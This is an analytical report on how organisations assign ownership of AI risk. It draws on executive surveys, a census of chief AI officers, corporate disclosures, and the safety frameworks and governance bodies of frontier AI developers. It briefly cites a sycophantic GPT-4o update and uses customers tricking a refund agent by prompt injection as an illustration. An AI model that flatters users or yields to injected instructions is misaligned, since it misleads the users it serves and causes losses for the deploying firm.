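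| Pearl Meyer, Jayne and Thies | 11 directors, 41 top executives, 58 others | Which level needs "the most attention and capability" to manage AI? | Top executives, according to 45% of directors and 32% of top executives |
| Pearl Meyer, Thies and Jayne | 116 directors, executives and managers | Is there consistently "clear executive ownership for AI-related decisions"? | Yes, 48% |

### How the respondent's job shapes the answer

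Security chiefs' answers about their role in AI governance vary widely with the question asked. In *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, a survey of 650 security chiefs by the security software company Splunk, 96% said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. In the IANS and Artico survey, about 18% of security chiefs across all firm sizes said they held primary accountability for AI governance. Both figures can be true, because many people can be responsible for part of the work while only one has primary accountability. A board that read only Splunk's figure could wrongly conclude that its security chief was managing all of the firm's AI risk.

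People in different jobs also disagree about who sets AI strategy. Nearly half of the chief executives BCG surveyed said they led on AI, but The Futurum Group's *The New AI Workforce*, based on a survey of 775 technology leaders and practitioners, reports that ownership of AI strategy has shifted decisively to senior technology executives. Each group may be thinking of the part of the strategy it can see. For example, a chief executive sets strategy by announcing that customer service will use AI, and a technology chief also sets strategy by deciding which systems the AI agent can reach.

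IBM's surveys show the same thing. Among the AI leaders in the November study, 61% said AI decision rights were clearly defined and consistently applied. But in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Where AI breaks or breaks through*, seven in ten of 1,000 top executives reported unclear decision rights, fuzzy accountability and governance that could not keep up. AI leaders often write the rules on decision rights, so they naturally find them clear. The second figure also combines three complaints, so it is hard to tell how many executives had a problem with decision rights in particular.

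The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 CIOs, chief technology officers and similar executives. Two-thirds said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control, and 70 per cent said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track. If they are right, a firm could name its CIO as the owner of AI governance and still run agents that the CIO does not know about.

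The directors and executives in such surveys mostly seem to come from different firms, so a gap between the groups does not prove that people within any one firm disagree. Even if half of firms had a clear owner of AI risk and everyone knew whether their firm did, a sample of 11 directors and 41 executives could produce quite different percentages by chance. Pressure from leaders may also distort the answers. In Futurum's survey, 30% of respondents said leaders had pushed them to inflate AI results.

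### Which department leads, and how confident people feel

The IAPP survey also asked whether respondents were confident that their organisation complied with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the share was 74% where an ethics and compliance department led AI governance, 67% where privacy led and 36% where IT led. The report concludes that privacy and ethics departments are probably better choices to lead it, and that IT is a poor one.

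This is a weak basis for choosing a department. Ethics and compliance led in only about 30 organisations, which averaged 43,460 employees against 24,565 for the whole sample, and the report links size to confidence. Organisations where IT led were less likely to use AI at all, so some may have had little reason to study the law.

A respondent's confidence also doesn't show that the firm complies. None of the Act's obligations applied yet in spring 2024, so nobody could have checked these answers against a regulator's findings. IT staff may be less confident because they know more about what their systems do. Many IAPP members work in privacy, so some respondents were in effect rating their own department.

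A later survey by IANS and Artico has a similar problem. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on 113 security chiefs. Among those optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% said ownership of AI governance was clearly defined, compared with 40% of the pessimists. Clear ownership may well give security chiefs grounds for optimism. But a chief who is optimistic in general might answer both questions more favourably, and the optimists were also more likely to have a full staff and control of the budget.

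AdExchanger, a trade publication, misreported the IAPP's figures, saying that 67% of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance. The IAPP's figure was 22%. The 67% appears to be the share of people who felt confident about compliance at companies where the privacy function already led AI governance.

### What a governance delay means

In IBM's November study, 75% of AI leaders said that governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action. Some controls are meant to cause delay, so this figure doesn't prove that firms have too many. For example, if the retailer requires an employee to approve refunds above $50, the agent has to wait for that approval before issuing one.

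As with Amazon's extra reviews, the published figure does not show whether the delays caught anything dangerous. It also combines delays that need different fixes. The retailer needs another reviewer if the agent's launch is delayed because one reviewer is overworked, but if three executives each think someone else must approve the launch, it needs to decide who has the right to approve it. In that second case, more governance would make the launch faster.

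The same study gives some reason to suspect the second problem. In it, 73% of AI leaders said their organisation had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, but only 61% said decision rights were clear and consistently applied. So at least 12% said their organisation had defined where oversight was required but did not report clear and consistently applied decision rights. These leaders are also the most likely to notice a delay, since many of them have to show that AI is creating value. A risk officer might instead see the same week of waiting as time that testers used to find the payment bug.

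### Findings that more than one sponsor supports

The best-supported finding is that firms have not settled on one kind of executive or department to own AI risk. No title exceeds 38% in any size band of the IANS and Artico survey, and no department exceeds 22% in the IAPP's. Verdantix and IBM both found that chief AI officers seldom control investment, although the two surveys asked different people about different degrees of control. In surveys by the Conference Board, Pearl Meyer and IBM, between 37% and about 70% of respondents reported unclear or inconsistent ownership, depending on the wording and on who answered.

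Other findings have much less evidence behind them. The 76% of firms with a chief AI officer and the 75% reporting delays are figures from IBM alone. Only IANS and Artico report the detailed pattern by firm size, and only the IAPP reports a link between the leading department and confidence in compliance with the Act.

Most of the surveys' sponsors gain when firms worry about who owns AI risk, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be. Artico recruits security executives, Pearl Meyer advises on leadership, ISACA sells credentials in AI risk, and IBM sells consulting. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors have more reason to ask whether ownership is unclear than whether unclear ownership has ever led to a missing control.

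A better survey would ask about particular AI systems. Researchers could choose 200 AI agents already in use and separately question each agent's product manager, the security chief and a senior executive. They would ask who can stop the agent, who must keep its controls working, and who accepted the remaining risk. The firm would have a clear owner for the agent if all three people named the same person. Three people who each named someone different could all have honestly told IBM or Pearl Meyer that ownership was clear.

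## Job titles and company disclosures: what outsiders can check

Executives' job titles, annual reports and company websites are public, so outsiders can study them without asking companies who is in charge of AI. Researchers have used these records to count AI executives, look for oversight bodies and list the AI risks that companies acknowledge. These records are easier to check than survey answers. But a title or a paragraph in an annual report doesn't show that a control works, and a specific control like the retailer's refund cap would probably never appear in its annual report.

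### A census of AI executives

Schmitt, who argues that a chief AI officer needs a budget and formal decision rights, has also counted how many organisations have one. The main source is BoardEx, a commercial database that records the titles, seniority and dates in post of directors and senior managers worldwide. Schmitt searched it for titles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 754 terms of office.

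Schmitt then counted a title as chief-level only if it included "chief", "officer" and a reference to AI. He classed chief-level titles that also named another field, such as chief data and AI officer, as hybrid and the rest as dedicated. Schmitt put heads of AI in a separate group and left out researchers, vice presidents and directors of AI.

By August 2026, 258 organisations had a chief-level AI executive, up from 29 in 2022. Of these, 127 had a dedicated officer and 134 had a hybrid one; three had both. Adding organisations that had only a head of AI brings the total to 310.

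Schmitt checked the trend against appointment announcements in S&P Capital IQ, a financial database, and mentions of the title in US securities filings. Both also rose sharply from 2023, so the growth is probably not just due to BoardEx adding more people. Some of it may still be relabelling, since a firm that renames its chief data officer "chief data and AI officer" adds one to the count even if nobody's work changes.

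The rule also misses firms that split responsibility for AI among several executives. If the retailer gave the job to a committee of its security, legal and data chiefs, no executive would have an AI title, and Schmitt would count the retailer with firms that had done nothing.

### Which companies appoint one

Schmitt followed 6,801 US companies from 2016 to 2025 to find out which ones appointed AI executives. Each company contributed one observation a year until it appointed its first AI executive, for a total of 48,882 firm-years. Only 70 companies, about 1%, made an appointment.

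Larger companies were more likely to make an appointment, with nearly 40% higher odds for each doubling of assets. Technology companies had about five times the odds of other companies. After adjustment for size and industry, companies that already had a chief data or digital officer had 2.5 times the odds of those that did not. This last estimate is imprecise because there were so few appointments, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1.2 to 5 times the odds.

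Companies in regulated industries showed no statistically significant difference in their likelihood of having an AI executive once Schmitt accounted for size and technology. This is mild evidence against the idea that companies create the post mainly because regulators are watching. The link between having a chief data officer and having an AI executive has at least two possible explanations. Companies with both may have data systems that make AI more useful, or they may like creating executive titles. The analysis includes no measure of AI incidents, so it can't show whether companies appoint an AI executive before or after something goes wrong.

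Few of these executives seem to be very senior. BoardEx classed only 10% of dedicated chief AI officers' terms as board-level. Schmitt searched Execucomp, a database of the top executives whom US companies name in their pay disclosures, and found nine titles that mentioned AI in its entire history. These figures don't show how many officers lack authority, because an executive can have the power to stop a launch without being on the board or among the best paid.

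The announcements give some idea of what companies want from the job. Schmitt searched 141 of them for words associated with five functions. Words for value creation appeared in 83% and words for governance and risk in 23%. The 23% may be too high, because the search included the appointee's biography, where "compliance" might describe a previous job. But companies write press releases for investors and may leave out dull duties. Still, an officer hired mainly to create value will probably face the conflict that multitask theory predicts.

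### How long AI executives stay

Schmitt estimates a median tenure of 37 months for dedicated chief AI officers and 48 months for hybrids, and about 74% of dedicated officers were still in post after two years. By contrast, a Forbes article claimed in 2025 that these positions often dissolve within two years. That would hurt risk work, because a control that takes a year to fund and build could easily lose its sponsor halfway through.

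If Schmitt had counted only people who had already left, the median term for dedicated officers would have been 16 months. The difference arises because most dedicated officers started recently, and only 43 of their 177 terms had ended by August 2026. Someone appointed in early 2025 who has already left must have had a short term, while someone appointed the same day who stays five years won't appear among the completed terms until 2030.

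The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate how long people stay in a role when some are still in it, includes each person for as long as researchers can observe them. Suppose 100 firms each appoint an AI officer and ten officers leave in the first year, so 90% stay at least a year. Of the remaining 90, 50 have only just completed their first year, so the second-year estimate excludes them. Eight of the other 40 leave during their second year, so 80% of that group stay. The estimated chance of staying two years is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. By contrast, the median term among the 18 officers who have left is less than a year, because ten of them left in their first year.

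The 37-month estimate depends heavily on the few people appointed before mid-2023 and assumes that newer officers will leave at similar rates. If BoardEx is slow to record departures, tenures will look too long.

How long a person holds a post is also different from how long the post exists. Of the 310 organisations that had ever had a chief-level AI executive, 52 (17%) had none in August 2026. (By coincidence, 310 organisations also currently have either a chief-level AI executive or a head of AI.) Some of the 52 may have abolished the post, while others may have a successor whom BoardEx has not yet recorded.

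### Why IBM found so many more

IBM reported that 76% of the 2,000 organisations in its 2026 survey, or about 1,520, had a chief AI officer. That is nearly six times as many as Schmitt found worldwide.

The two samples cover different kinds of organisation. IBM surveyed chief executives and equivalent leaders in 33 geographies, while Schmitt's US panel includes thousands of smaller companies that would have little use for another executive. The typical company that appointed an AI executive had about 11 times the assets of the typical company in the panel. If IBM's sample was mostly large organisations, its percentage should be much higher than 1%.

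But the difference in samples can't explain everything. Even if all 258 organisations in Schmitt's census had taken part in IBM's survey, they would have made up only 13% of it. Most of the officers whom IBM's respondents had in mind must therefore be missing from the census.

Some firms that reported a chief AI officer to IBM will be missing from Schmitt's count because of gaps in BoardEx, which mainly covers listed companies and large private ones. Others will be missing because their chief executives use the title loosely. A chief executive might report having a chief AI officer when the firm's CIO runs its AI projects, or when it has a vice president of AI, and Schmitt's rule excludes both. The available data aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from each cause. Survey results also differ. Verdantix found a chief AI officer at 48% of the firms in its sample, which suggests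 that the answer depends a lot on who is asked and what they think the title means.

The growth rates also differ widely. IBM's figure nearly tripled in a year, while Schmitt's count grew by about a third between the end of 2025 and August 2026, from at most 195 organisations to 258. Schmitt's count still shows rapid growth, but it gives little support to the idea that half of all organisations created the post in a single year.

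| Figure | What it measures | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 76% (IBM) | Leaders who report having a chief AI officer | Most leaders in this sample think someone fills the role |
| 258 organisations (Schmitt) | Chief-level AI titles recorded in BoardEx | A rough minimum for the number worldwide, and the upward trend |
| 70 appointments in 48,882 firm-years (Schmitt) | First recorded appointments at US companies | Which kinds of company are more likely to appoint one |

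These figures can't show how many firms have someone who controls AI risk, because a chief AI officer may have no risk duties and a firm without one may still have an excellent risk team.

### How many AI roles can block a system

Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, asked about authority directly. They surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations in six world regions, of which 73% already used AI and another 14% planned to within 18 months. The survey covered several roles, including chief AI officers, responsible AI leads, algorithmic auditors and governance committees. It then asked how much authority the most senior role had:

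| Authority of the most senior AI governance role | Organisations | Share of the 285 that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Can veto or approve AI systems | 58 | 20% |
| Advises, with influence | 113 | 40% |
| Limited to documentation or compliance | 56 | 20% |
| Symbolic | 39 | 14% |
| Not sure | 19 | 7% |

About one in five organisations that answered (58 of 285) had a role with a veto, or 17% of the full sample. These percentages are uncertain because the paper's figures are not quite consistent. It describes the 285 answers as coming from organisations with at least one formal AI governance role, but its other results imply that only about 214 organisations had one. At least 71 of the answers therefore seem to have come from organisations without a formal role, perhaps from people describing an informal arrangement. If all 58 vetoes belonged to the 214 organisations with formal roles, 27% of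 those organisations would have had one.

The sample probably overrepresents organisations with dedicated AI roles. The researchers found participants partly by searching company websites and job advertisements for terms like "CAIO" and "AI governance committee", and they asked recipients to forward the questionnaire. Even so, only about 39 of the 351 organisations (11%) had a chief AI officer, judging by the regional figures. Nearly half of the sample had fewer than 250 employees, which partly explains why this share is so far below IBM's 76%.

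A reported veto may also never have been used, and the survey did not ask how many systems the role had delayed or rejected. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* also reports that 79 of the 282 respondents who answered a question about reporting lines (28%) did not know whom the role reported to, which suggests that some did not know their own arrangements well. An engineer at the retailer who wanted to stop the refund agent would need to know the reporting line quickly.

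### Oversight bodies and teams

The AI Company Data Initiative searches companies' public disclosures for evidence of oversight bodies and teams. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) gives its results for 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers gathered annual reports, policies and web pages, then used a language model to fill in a standard questionnaire for each company. They told the model to answer only where a document contained explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

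In total, 40% of companies reported that the board or a committee oversaw AI, and 31% reported a team or other resource dedicated to AI governance. At least 9% therefore reported oversight without reporting a dedicated resource. The share could be much larger, because some companies that reported a dedicated resource may not have reported board or committee oversight.

Companies that reported a dedicated AI resource most often named the data protection officer, whose main job is usually privacy. This is closer to adding AI to an existing job than to creating a dedicated AI risk role. Only 3.8% of companies reported an AI ethics committee, and 2.5% reported a taskforce for AI safety and security.

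Fewer companies gave evidence of anything close to a working control. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 15.4% said they could trace the ethical effects of their AI systems to a responsible person or organisation. Only 12.4% reported a human oversight policy, and 2.7% reported a formal register of AI models. Of the 836 companies that reported assessing the impact of their AI, 29% also reported a human oversight policy. An assessment might show the retailer that customers can trick its refund agent, but the retailer still has to make someone responsible for stepping in.

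A company may have a team or policy that it does not disclose. The researchers coded unclear cases as "insufficient information", but summaries can easily lose this distinction. According to the report, 72% of companies did not report conducting any AI impact assessment, which Thomson Reuters summarized as 72% of companies that "conduct no AI impact assessments". The title of Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* has a similar problem, since a board can govern AI without publishing the details.

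The researchers also favoured large companies and sectors where they thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, so the sample doesn't represent business as a whole. Larger companies disclosed more. About 47% of those worth at least $50 billion reported dedicated resources, compared with 22% of those worth less than $2 billion. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in staff and money, but some may arise because large companies publish much longer reports.

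### Which risks companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI risks 200 listed companies acknowledged. The sample included the 100 largest in the world by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The study searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to loss of human control. A language model classified the relevant passages, and human reviewers decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, and did not have to describe any response.

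Even by this low standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. For this estimate, they counted each randomly drawn company nine times because it represented nine companies in its range.

Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% the use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and 2% misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Of the 13 companies that developed general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic.

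Saeri and colleagues then compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk. The experts had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, and how responsible AI developers, infrastructure suppliers and deployers were for addressing it. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale was associated with an increase of 7.4 percentage points.

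There was no apparent link between how responsible experts considered companies for a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. For example, experts gave companies that deploy AI a responsibility score of 4.7 out of 5 for risks that arise when several AI systems interact, such as when a retailer's refund agent negotiates with customers' own AI agents. The score for discrimination was 4.3. Yet only 1% of these companies acknowledged the interaction risks, while 43% acknowledged discrimination.

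This result is weaker than it may sound because experts rated deployers between 3.7 and 4.7 for almost every risk, and a link is hard to detect when scores differ so little. Discrimination has also been in the news for years, so companies have had more time to write about it. The vulnerability result suggests that companies talk about risks that could hurt them. They may have less reason to mention risks that they are responsible for but that harm other people, which would fit the theory of accountability externalities.

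### Why disclosure is a weak proxy for control

Company disclosures don't reliably show which AI risks a company controls. The retailer's payment engineers may have capped refunds years before anyone bought an AI agent, and its lawyers may see no reason to put the cap in an annual report. Publishing the exact limit could even help an attacker. The retailer could also accurately warn investors that criminals may manipulate its AI systems even if nobody has built the approval step.

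Suppose that half of all retailers have a working refund cap, and that 40% of retailers with a cap and 30% of those without one mention AI fraud in their reports. These rates are invented for illustration. Of 100 retailers, 35 would mention AI fraud, and 20 of those would have a cap. An investor who read about AI fraud in a retailer's report could then raise the estimated chance of a cap from 50% to 57%. If the report didn't mention it, the estimate would fall to 46%. Nobody appears to have measured the real rates, and doing so would require inspecting companies' systems as well as their documents.

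Changes in disclosure over time are just as hard to interpret. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing a material AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. A review by the accounting firm EY, described in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Corporate boards triple AI oversight assignments as technology governance takes priority*, found that the number of S&P 500 companies disclosing a board committee responsible for AI more than tripled in 2025. This was most often the existing audit committee. Companies were using more AI, and some probably did improve their oversight. But lawyers also copy one another's risk warnings, and a board can quickly add AI to a committee's listed duties without improving oversight.

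Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one action to reduce AI risk, more than the 68 that acknowledged any of the 24 risks. But companies rarely explained which risk an action was meant to address. A sentence about "human oversight" could refer to a reviewer who checks every large refund or to a manager who reads a quarterly summary.

The researchers also emailed 173 companies to give them a chance to correct the record. They received 16 replies, so the results are still based almost entirely on what companies had chosen to publish by early 2026.

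Better disclosure rules might still change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on Britain's requirement that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. But emissions are easier to compare than AI risk, because every company can report them in tonnes and AI risk has no common unit. The Hiroshima AI Process, an international initiative, has a structured framework for voluntary reporting, but a company can use it to describe its risk management without naming any risk it faces.

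Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. The retailer would have to say that its refund cap and approval step address fraud by prompt injection. If it also gave the date of the last test and the job title of whoever can shut the agent off, outsiders would at least have something specific to ask about.

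## AI developers' safety frameworks: named owners, review bodies and their durability

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks that explain which dangers they test for, what they will do about them and who decides. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and most such risk management is still voluntary.

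The frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they would not cover anything as small as the retailer's refund fraud. But many name offices and committees, so outsiders can ask who could have stopped a particular launch.

### How 12 frameworks score

Companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if the company doesn't mention it, 25% for a partial answer, 50% for a decent answer with important gaps, 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A company scores lower for saying it "may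 consider" something than for saying it will do it. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

The criteria come from a scheme that Campos and colleagues proposed. Two of them, Campos and Papadatos, also co-wrote the evaluation, so they were scoring companies against their own proposal. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

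Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic led with 49% and the median was 20%. The main governance results were very uneven:

| What the company should have | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Nine of 12 at 25% or below |
| A management risk committee | G42, 90% | Median 0% |
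| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of 12 at 0% |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | Ten of 12 at 50% or above |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | Seven of 12 at 0% |
| A board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine of 12 at 10% or below |

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is therefore mainly a problem of adoption, since banks and airlines worked out most of these arrangements long ago. Some of the best provisions come from companies that don't build the most capable models. Another possible explanation they consider is that these companies can publish such commitments more easily because they are unlikely to have to keep them.

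Ten companies explain fairly well how they decide to launch a model, but nine barely identify who owns the risk. OpenAI is among the nine low scorers on ownership, yet its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That is close to the standard definition of a risk owner, so a low score doesn't mean that nobody decides. Most frameworks lack an owner below the chief executive, such as a named manager who has to keep the risk of cyberattacks within limits between launches. Microsoft scored highest because it delegates this authority to designated senior executives.

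G42's committee consists of the company's top lawyer, two leaders from its responsible AI staff and its head of technology risk. Judging by their titles, none of them is responsible for a product, which should make the committee more willing to object. But it may also leave the committee dependent on product teams for information, as NASA's safety offices were.

### Who can stop a launch at Anthropic and OpenAI

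Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest in December. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. When the company published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, it still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

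| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff, who report on a model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Who advises? | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
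| Who can overrule? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports | The board may reverse a decision |
| Who checks afterwards? | An outside firm reviews procedure about once a year, and outsiders review some Risk Reports | The company investigates reported violations |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy and oversees its implementation, including whether the work has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this was a first-line role, which involves making decisions, or a second-line role, which involves challenging them. The current policy makes it both, because the officer approves launches and also receives reports that the company has broken its own rules.

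Anthropic has tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Staff can report a violation to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and they must be able to take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

The officer's role also need not be dedicated to AI risk. The policy requires only "a designated member of staff", and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the title to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. An executive that senior is hard to ignore, but someone who leads the company's research also has a strong interest in seeing its models released. Multitask theory would predict that the risk duties suffer when they conflict with that interest.

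OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reads the reports on a new model and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. The recommendation goes to the chief executive, who can reject it.

OpenAI's advisory group has little protection from a chief executive who wants to move quickly. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without its participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee but 50% for its ability to challenge management. By Schmitt's reasoning, advisers without decision rights are unlikely to change much, though OpenAI's board can intervene if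 it learns of a disagreement in time.

Anthropic therefore gives its officer more authority than OpenAI does, while OpenAI separates its advisers more clearly from the person who decides. Neither company gives an independent person a veto. The board comes closest to filling that role, but it meets less often and depends on reports from the executives it would overrule.

Both structures also apply only to the risks a framework covers. OpenAI published its framework nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the framework did not require a test for sycophancy. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

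Some of Anthropic's scores are out of date because it has rewritten its framework. Its 75% for external review may now be too low. The annual review still covers only procedure, but outside reviewers of a Risk Report must assess its reasoning and say where they disagree. A Risk Report review is required only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can request one at other times and must approve the reviewers.

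Anthropic's 75% score for go/no-go rules may now be too high. Its current policy still makes clear who will decide, but the decisions are harder to predict. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Otherwise it must explain why the benefits justify the risk.

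The board's role has grown in one respect. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already create similar dangers. The extra check is sensible because almost any single launch can look harmless by that standard. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

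### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance. In version 2.0 of its framework, it named three councils that could review its decisions: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but readers can no longer tell which body advises or whether any can block a model. The company scored 10% each for internal and external audit, so it is also unclear who checks its decisions afterwards.

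Google DeepMind loosened its written commitments at the same time. It had said it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe) through adversarial tests and new threat models, but now says it may update them if it considers this necessary. The new version of its framework also lets the company justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models.

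xAI, which makes the Grok models, scored 16% for governance and 10% for its go/no-go rules. Stelling and colleagues found little on who owns its risks and no structured way of reporting them to senior managers or the board. The company says that it "may" shut down a system temporarily if the risk is serious enough, and promises to review its own compliance regularly, without independent audit. Its best governance scores, at 75%, include one for protecting employees who report violations. That protection could matter a great deal in a company where outsiders can't see who decides.

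xAI also weakened its framework between February and August 2025. It had committed to letting external testers attack its safeguards, but the final August version says only that xAI may give them fuller versions of its publications. The final version also omits the February draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. The company may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but it published no explanation, so the timing looks bad.

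### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now push frontier developers to assign responsibility. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The code asks signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks at every level of the company, give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. A template based on the code, by the research organisation METR (2025), has a heading for each of these three measures.

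The code separates responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, providing support and monitoring, and assuring that the process works. This is very close to the three lines model with the board added. The part about resources may be the most useful, because controls would stay in the backlog if their named owner had no engineers. But a company still chooses who fills each role, and can make an executive with launch targets the risk owner.

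California's SB 53 requires less detail. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and explain the internal governance practices they use to ensure they follow it. The framework must also cover models they use only internally. The law does not require a risk officer or committee, or give anyone a veto.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This could help a risk officer, who can now tell the chief executive that skipping a test might be illegal. But it also gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", or to replace a promise to test every model within 30 days with a promise of appropriate tests, which the company probably can't break.

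Some developers now keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their broader safety policies. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its existing policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, includes a section on allocating responsibility for risk management. OpenAI says its older framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Separate documents make it easier for a company to keep ambitious voluntary goals, but regulators may be able to enforce only the narrower commitments in the compliance document.

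### Posts that outlast the rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version included a commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the ninth keeps the post. The policy no longer includes the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell short, and the officer now enforces a substantially different policy.

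Anthropic says it made the change because one company cannot make the industry safe alone. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic made it publicly. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at other companies. But the original commitment needed to withstand competitive pressure above all. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

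In place of some fixed requirements, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and grades its own progress on them. It describes the roadmap as a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise because it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. This openly acknowledges that safety work has to compete with other work, even at a company founded with safety as a central aim. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. Both are progress, but neither is evidence that a new control works.

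OpenAI also kept its advisory group in the second version of its framework. It had created the group, along with a dedicated Preparedness team, in the first version (OpenAI, 2023). The second version gave lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous adversarial testing. The first version had also promised a dedicated workstream to look for new kinds of catastrophic risk. When Stelling and colleagues scored the second version, no company had a serious commitment of this sort.

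### When a company disbands a safety team

Teams have been less durable than posts. In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and across its product teams.

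Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. The company said those members would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta.

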